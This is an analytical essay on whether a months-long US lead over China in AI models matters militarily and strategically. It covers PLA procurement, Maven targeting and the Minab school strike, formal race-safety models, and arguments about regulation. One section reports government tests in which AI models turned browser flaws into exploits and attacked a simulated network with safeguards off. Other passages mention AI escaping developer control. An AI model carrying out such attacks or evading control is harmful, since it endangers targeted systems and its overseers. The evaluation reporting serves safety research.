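A new AI model adds little to a country's military power until its armed forces can use it. Engineers have to build a system around the model and test it, and officials have to buy it. Soldiers then have to learn to use it, and commanders have to change doctrine, the agreed methods by which a force fights. These steps often take years, whereas the best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind the best American ones.

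Each step adds its own delay, so the country with the better model may not be the first to use it widely. Suppose China gets a model of a given quality seven months after the United States. If both armed forces need three years to bring it into wide use, China stays seven months behind. If China needs only two years and the United States still needs three, China finishes five months ahead. If China needs five years, it finishes 31 months behind.

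### Horowitz's adoption theory

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that to benefit from a military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, for example, but the United States and Japan did more to work out how to fight with them.

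An expensive innovation that requires little reorganisation favours rich countries that are already powerful. One that requires deep reorganisation can hurt them, because their officers have built careers on the old methods. A newer or less successful force has less to give up and may adapt sooner.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any one weapon. Private companies drive much of AI's development, so military uses could spread quickly and leave the first country to adopt them with only a brief advantage. *Engines of power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, describes how Russia's armed forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but, unlike Britain's, could not exploit electrification fully because their country's electrical industry was too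 weak.

The theory doesn't clearly favour either country in AI. The United States has more money and far more recent experience of war, but also a large military bureaucracy with settled habits. China has a strong manufacturing base and a leadership determined to reorganise its forces, but they haven't been tested. An organisation's ability to change is also hard to measure before it has succeeded or failed, so the theory explains past winners better than it predicts future ones.

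### From model to armed force

The United States and China can both give their military staff commercial language models quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform offering Google's Gemini to millions of its staff, and said xAI would soon add its models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is trying out models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

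*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes some of the PLA's requests to suppliers. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls forbid it to buy.

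McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories would also slow the PLA. That is likely for tasks a chatbot can do on its own, such as translation, but a slightly worse translation tool is unlikely to decide a war. The documents also don't show how widely the PLA uses either the models or the chips.

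Procurement matters more for more complicated systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes to see what worked. The requests included tools for finding American ships and submarines, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. None was for a major weapons system, and the documents don't show whether the PLA adopted any of the results.

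The PLA is only partly open to new suppliers. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, and state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still win the most AI work, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. American procurement has problems too. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

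Training and doctrine seem to be China's weakest steps. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from journals with PLA ties. The articles report too little real-world data, especially from underwater and air combat, and commanders who know too little about AI. The PLA has long worried about officers who struggle to judge a situation or make their own decisions, and it hopes AI advice will help. But an officer who can't judge a situation alone may fail to notice when the AI is wrong.

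Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI for logistics and training. They found only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up battlefield decisions or coordinate groups of machines, with no evidence of working applications. Their sources were public and ended in July 2025, so the PLA may have made progress since then or kept some progress secret.

The PLA has not fought a war for decades, and corruption investigations have removed many of its commanders. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that eight of the 42 military officers chosen for the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022 had since lost their places or come under investigation. The Pentagon expects short-term disruption but thinks the purge could eventually make the PLA more effective.

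Better models also can't make up for missing equipment. According to the same report, China almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft to carry a large invasion force to Taiwan. Its armed forces would also probably struggle to check the results of a missile strike quickly enough to order another. But China has more than 500 satellites that can gather intelligence and dominates the world market for commercial drones. If a war used up large numbers of cheap drones, China's factories might matter more than America's lead in models.

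### Japan, South Korea and NATO

America's allies mostly rely on American AI, so their delays come from the later steps. NATO bought a version of Maven, the American targeting system, in 2025. Japan's 2026 defence budget included about 100 billion yen ($640 million) for SHIELD, a network of air, surface and underwater drones to defend its coasts. The government wants it in place by March 2028 and expects to import many of the first drones because that is faster than developing them at home.

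South Korea has a more urgent reason to automate. Its armed forces shrank by about 20% in six years, to 450,000 people in 2025, mainly because there were fewer young men to conscript. The defence ministry has set up an AI research centre and plans to train "500,000 drone warriors", so that using a drone becomes a basic skill for soldiers. In Horowitz's terms, this is an organisational change as well as a purchase. Because South Korea has little choice, its forces may manage the change faster than a larger force with more recruits.

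Neither programme depends much on having the best current AI model. Japan needs drones, operators and a command system that connects them, and a Japanese navy short of trained crews would gain more from filling those posts than from updating last year's software.

### Cyber operations

A few months can matter more in cyber operations, because the model does much of the work itself and a better one can be useful within days. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. K3 did not turn any of them into a full exploit, one that lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The leading American models did so for an average of 20. With only 41 flaws tested, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, still far below the American models' 49%.

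K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

These results were preliminary, and the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from the browser test alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The tests therefore don't show that any model could break into a well-defended military network. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model.

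The American lead in this field may not last long. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, another Chinese model released a month before K3, reached step 11 on average in the same simulation. K3 got six steps further, a gain equal to about half the remaining gap between K3 and the best American models.

A government with a lead of this kind could use it to attack a rival's systems or to find and repair the flaws in its own. A repaired flaw is useless to every attacker, so a few months of defensive work could protect a country even after its rival has caught up. This is an argument for giving security teams early access to a model, but not necessarily for releasing it to the public quickly.

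Patient human work can also make up for a weaker model. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, before today's models existed, Chinese state hackers gained access to American infrastructure that they could disrupt in a war. The Pentagon thinks China could already disrupt a gas pipeline for days or weeks. But it also expects the PLA, which has little combat experience, to have trouble combining cyberattacks with other operations, so organisation limits what a force can gain even from software that works immediately.

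### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, identifies possible targets and helps officers choose how to attack them. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the software company Palantir now supplies the main system. A 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco, *Building the Tech Coalition*, described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent years improving its use of Maven in repeated exercises. Eventually, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

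The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and had struck 13,000 targets within a month. Project Maven had begun nearly nine years earlier, a period many times longer than the gap between American and Chinese models. The United States owed this speed to years of practice as well as to good software.

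Speed did not win the war. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Targeting systems can produce more targets, but they don't show whether destroying those targets will make an enemy give in.

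Iran had no AI developer near the frontier, so the American lead was far larger than any it is likely to have over China. The war is therefore some evidence that a lead in AI does not readily bring victory, but it is only one case. Geography also helped Iran, which could threaten a narrow shipping route with cheap weapons. And the United States might have done worse without Maven, or better with more realistic aims.

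### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By most reports, the strike killed more than 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

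The Minab school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from an analysis of satellite images that the school's separate entrance was about ten years old and that its play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Experts replied that being next to a military site didn't make the school a legitimate target.

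By late November, the US government had still not published its findings on what went wrong. An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site, but four months later the government had not directly accepted blame. Press reports say the unreleased Pentagon review cites outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. IBTimes UK's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), therefore goes further than the findings the article reports.

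Bloomberg, cited by EconoTimes, reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude was working with Maven at the time to identify points of interest, though it does not directly create targets. Dario Amodei has said he doesn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

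These accounts could all be true. Software working from an old record could have suggested the site, and an officer who trusted the record could have approved it. In that case, either a better model or a more careful officer might have identified the playground, and the fault would not lie solely with the software or the officer.

Checking targets properly need not have slowed the campaign much. Another half hour of one person's time on each of the first 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, or one shift for about 63 people, who could have done most of it before the war. A high strike rate makes such checks more important, because even a 1% error rate would mean 130 mistakes among 13,000 targets. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and now also uses AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

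In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the system had reduced it. The rise may have had little to do with the software, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, around the time Maven began. Still, although supporters often argue that AI targeting makes strikes more accurate, there is no good evidence yet that it has made war safer for civilians.

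### Rules on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. No treaty in force bans such weapons. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

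China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. Japan says it won't develop lethal weapons that work without human involvement, and in 2025 its defence ministry published guidelines for checking weapons against that commitment during research and development.

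International declarations have had little effect on the two leading countries, the United States and China. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, endorsed non-binding guidelines on military AI at a summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

These rules have probably caused little military disadvantage so far. Wang and colleagues note that people still control most drones in the war in Ukraine by hand, and the shortfall in the Pentagon's drone programme had more to do with production and buying than with ethics reviews. A strict rule could become a greater disadvantage in future. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that needs permission to fire becomes useless, while an autonomous one can continue.

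Restrictions set by AI companies can limit one side's military more than the other's. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. A Chinese developer would probably find it much harder to refuse the PLA publicly. But the Pentagon could turn to other American suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal alone did not cut off its access to frontier models.

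Petraeus believes a person approved the Minab strike. If so, rules that apply only to autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A person who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may offer little more protection than no person. Rules about how current the intelligence must be and how long someone must spend checking it would address that danger more directly.

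### What nuclear weapons limit

A large lead in conventional or cyber forces is less useful against a country with nuclear weapons. China had just over 600 warheads in 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of 600 warheads, 30 would survive, enough to kill millions of people. A decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate all rivals, would require near-perfect success against those weapons, and an attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions.

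AI could weaken this protection by helping to find missile launchers and submarines. The PLA has shown interest in this by requesting tools to detect American vessels under the sea. Submarines carry most of the warheads that the United States keeps ready for use, so a breakthrough in finding them would matter far more than a lead in chatbots. But the attacker would have to find nearly all of them at about the same time, and the other side could respond by changing routes, using decoys or building more weapons.

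China could also plan to launch sooner. The Pentagon thinks China is developing the ability to fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, so leaders would have very little time to discover a false alarm. An American lead that seemed to threaten China's deterrent could therefore make both countries less safe.

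The Pentagon says China has been unwilling to discuss reducing nuclear risks, with the one exception of the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The understanding includes no way to verify compliance and doesn't cover AI systems that advise the person who decides. A leader who had ten minutes to act after an AI system reported an attack would formally be in control, but might feel unable to overrule the system.

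Conventional strength still matters in a war between nuclear powers. The Pentagon thinks China increasingly wants its nuclear forces to discourage outsiders from joining a conventional war, such as one over Taiwan. If outsiders joined anyway and both sides avoided nuclear escalation, ships, missiles, drones and trained crews would largely decide the result. A few months' lead in AI models could help in such a war, especially in its first cyberattacks, but only if the armed forces had already learned to use the models.

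## Weighing lost speed against reduced risk

Premise 5 of the race argument is that the cautious side would lose more by falling behind than it would gain from caution. That depends partly on how much worse a disaster, such as losing control of AI, would be than losing the race. Suppose a precaution raises a country's chance of losing the race by ten percentage points. If the disaster would be no worse than losing the race, the precaution must cut the risk of disaster by more than ten points to be worthwhile. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, a cut of more than one point is enough.

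Nobody can measure these probabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data on more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Rivals also react to each other's precautions, which a simple sum leaves out. Researchers try to work out those reactions with mathematical models of races.

### A race in which safety costs speed

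Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that several later papers extend. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.25 therefore has a 75% chance of causing a disaster, however careful the other teams were.

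Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

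s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because a higher level would lose it the race and a lower one would gain it nothing.

With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. With a lead of 0.6, the safety level rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. If a leader with the 0.2 lead chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. It would prefer that gamble, worth about 0.3, to staying behind, worth 0.1.

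The leader can therefore be more cautious than the laggard and still win. In the first example, the laggard's safety level is 0.05, and the leader's is higher by exactly the size of its lead. Halving enmity (e) to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety level, just as doubling the lead would.

Both teams would gain from an enforceable agreement. If both chose complete safety in the first example, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.2. Without enforcement, the laggard could cut its safety level to just under 0.8 and win.

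Extra competitors make the race more dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public. With e = 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is about 59% for two teams and 79% for five. The leader can only be as cautious as its margin over the second-place team allows, and in AI that team is usually another American company. If all the American companies had to follow the same limits, the margin that mattered would be their larger lead over China. Shared American rules could therefore reduce the risk even if China ignored them.

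### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams with e = 0.8. In the right-hand column, capabilities vary twice as much, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
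|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Both capabilities | 59% | 35% |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is safest because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. If teams learn their rivals' capabilities, those far apart have less reason to cut corners, but those close together abandon most of their precautions.

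In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly settles the race. When luck matters more, public knowledge reduces the risk.

Their historical examples include the "missile gap" of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of Soviet numbers can't have been the only reason for the build-up.

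Estimates of the gap vary widely even for released AI models, and governments know much less about unreleased ones. The reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that better measurements would calm the race if they showed a wide gap, but could make it more reckless if they showed a narrow one and both governments thought a few weeks would decide the outcome.

### When a larger gap makes a race more dangerous

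In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger known lead never makes the race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find exceptions in a model where states learn over time. In each period, a state can use the technology immediately or wait to understand it better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, until a state reaches the highest level of knowledge and can use the technology safely.

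A state that is far behind usually waits, because it has little chance of winning even if it gambles. Two states that are level also have a reason to hold back, because each can hope to be first to a version that is both powerful and safe. The danger comes when a state is behind, badly wants to stop its rival, and has technology just good enough to win. That state may use a system it barely understands, and the leader may then hurry to finish first. When enmity is lower or the state that is behind is less capable, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap.

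A weaker nuclear power might behave like the frustrated laggard. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions could appeal to states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

This complicates the case for export controls. China has capable AI systems but is some months behind. Tighter controls might leave it too far behind to gamble, or might leave it desperate but still able to gamble. The model can't predict which is more likely, because nobody knows what chance a second-best AI system would have of winning.

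Stafford and colleagues also find that a small improvement in safety can increase total risk. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, states avoid the most powerful version available if each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, and always use it if that chance is below about 17%. A discovery that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although a much larger improvement would not.

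Many earlier models treat disaster as no worse than losing completely. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit and find that two self-interested states may both prefer to pause. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause, and if neither does, both race. In other cases, they may be willing to pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races past it. Opponents of an American slowdown fear that last outcome, which arises when the laggard has a chance of overtaking and worries too little about catastrophe.

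Roussel and colleagues see little room for a joint pause now, but think it is growing as people take the danger more seriously. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and Western opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what Beijing would accept.

### Why a lead of 0.2 is not a number of months

In *Racing to the Precipice*, one unit of capability is what a team would gain by going from complete safety to no precautions. Converting a seven-month lead into these units requires knowing how many months a developer could save by dropping every precaution, which nobody has measured. If the answer were ten, the lead would be 0.7 and, with e = 0.8, the leader's safety level would be about 0.88. If it were 35, the lead would be 0.2 and the safety level 0.25. The formula therefore can't show how long the United States could safely pause.

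The models also assume a single finish line and a disaster that harms everyone equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its model also simplifies the race by assuming two equal players who learn about safety at a fixed rate. In reality, companies and smaller states also compete, and all competitors can decide how much to spend on safety research.

Another doubtful assumption is that only the winner's precautions matter. Both the United States and China already use AI widely, so either could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version of their model in which both sides' precautions count. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its caution slows only itself but protects both. If the two sides' precautions count equally, neither knows its capability and enmity is 0.8, their formula implies that safety levels fall by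 40%.

### Abiri's case against deregulating for security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of winning the race first and regulating later "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer overall.

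Abiri's main contribution is the argument that if rivals catch up within months, a country that deregulates gets a short lead but takes on dangers that outlast it. Its rivals also deregulate to gain a lead, and every country ends up more exposed to misuse, accidents and manipulation.

The article considers these dangers over three periods. Manipulation is already a problem. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Companies have promised tools to trace the origin of images, but Abiri finds that, without a legal duty to introduce these tools, companies have done so patchily. Within a few years, AI could help many more people make biological weapons. Governments could counter this by requiring model tests and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Later still, a developer might be unable to recall a powerful system that had escaped its control.

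The argument works best for accidents, because a country's haste can harm its own people. In 1979 a Soviet biological weapons plant leaked anthrax into the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The argument works less well for misuse from abroad. If AI spreads as quickly as Abiri believes, a foreign propagandist can download a model that no American rule covers. Checks on DNA orders largely avoid this problem, because the supplier does them whichever model the customer used.

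Abiri argues that American leads disappear quickly, but the evidence stops in February 2025 and relies heavily on percentage differences in test scores, which understate the gap. Still, even a lead of three to eight months is short compared with the years that armed forces need to adopt a new technology. Unless AI progress becomes explosive, accepting more risk in exchange for speed is as poor a trade as Abiri says for most military purposes.

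### Values, bad rules and the cost of waiting

Some people would accept more danger because they care who wins. According to Abiri, Sam Altman sees AI as a "values contest" in which the first country to build very powerful AI could spread either democratic freedoms or surveillance and censorship. Abiri replies that authoritarian governments could copy or steal what democracies had built. This is only a partial answer, because those governments would also need chips and skilled people.

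Rendall and colleagues offer a better answer when they point out that the winner hardly matters if humanity loses control. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the winner keeps control only one time in four. Greater fear of the rival also makes the race more dangerous, because the leader's safety level falls as e rises. The fear may still be justified. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as a disaster can reasonably accept more risk to prevent it, provided that racing makes that dominance less likely.

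Other critics object that governments write bad rules, and Abiri agrees that some do. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Abiri contrasts it with American drug regulation, where the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months after 2012, as regulators gained more resources and fixed deadlines. This is good evidence that well-run reviews take less time than badly run ones, but it does not show that reviews cause no delay.

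Caution can also do harm by keeping useful AI from people. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars could halve that number, delaying them by a year would result in about 20,000 more deaths. Examples like this are hard to reconcile with Abiri's view that precautionary rules have few downsides even if very powerful AI never arrives.

The objection matters more for some rules than for others. Slow approval of driverless cars would delay them considerably, but a pause in training the largest AI models would barely do so, because the cars mostly use other systems. The size of the danger matters too. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 400,000 would save, on average, 20,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. But nobody can tell a risk that small from zero, so this kind of reasoning could justify almost any delay.

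### What each kind of caution buys

Precautions differ greatly in how much they slow development and what they prevent, but Premise 5 groups them all together as caution. The table roughly compares them for an American frontier developer.

| Kind of caution | Cost to speed | Gain in safety | Effect on the lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Some inconvenience for researchers | Keeps powerful models from thieves | Protects it |
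| Incident reporting | Very small | Helps others avoid the same failure | Almost none |
| Pre-release testing | Later sales, but little lost research | Finds dangerous abilities before the public can use them | Small, and possibly favourable |
| Bans on particular uses | Almost none for research | Prevents specific harms | Small, unless they cover important industrial or military uses |
| Training pause | Up to the length of the pause | Gives safety research time to catch up | Shortens it |

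Securing a model's weights, its trained parameters, is the easiest precaution to reconcile with the race argument, because it keeps a rival from closing the gap by stealing them, which gives the leader more time for other precautions. The strictest protection would slow research, because it would limit which staff could use a model and cut its computers off from the internet. Securing weights also doesn't prevent accidents with the developer's own systems, and it can't protect a model whose weights the developer publishes.

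Incident reports take little effort, but they help only if someone acts on them. They could also intensify the race if they revealed how capable an unreleased model was. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the full details to a regulator in confidence and telling competitors only what went wrong and how to prevent it.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. The developer can correct some mistakes later if customers use the model over the internet. In both cases, testing before release doesn't protect against harm the model causes inside the company before then. To cover that danger, evaluators would have to test the model before staff used it for research, which would slow progress more.

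Banning a particular use of AI can do very little harm. The EU's ban on using AI to read employees' emotions, for example, barely affects its economy and does not slow frontier research. A ban on AI in medical diagnosis would do far more harm, much of it to patients. Neither ban would do much to stop a developer from losing control of a model.

A training pause sacrifices the most speed and may reduce risk the most. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's AI exceeds what safety measures can handle. If it is ahead of safety by six months of full-speed progress, and safety improves half as fast as AI can, the firm would have to stop for 12 months to let safety catch up. That is longer than the American lead of about seven months. If safety improved at 90% of AI's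 full speed, a pause of just under seven months would be enough.

Faster safety research could therefore make a pause tolerable, but it would not necessarily persuade anyone to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that two firms may both keep racing even when safety improves almost as fast as AI itself can.

The calculation also assumes that safety research continues at the same rate during the pause. Some researchers argue that they need the newest models to discover how such models fail. Abiri answers that researchers have full access to existing models and still can't fix the failures they have found in them. That is convincing for a pause of several months, but less so for a pause of many years, since later models may fail in new ways.

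Abiri's precedent for pausing is the Asilomar conference of 1975. Scientists had voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the conference they agreed on levels of containment matched to each experiment's danger, and official American guidelines followed in 1976. Research resumed and flourished. But those scientists could largely agree on what counted as safe containment, and they were not trying to beat a rival state to a decisive weapon. AI developers have no comparable agreement on which tests a model must pass before training can safely resume.
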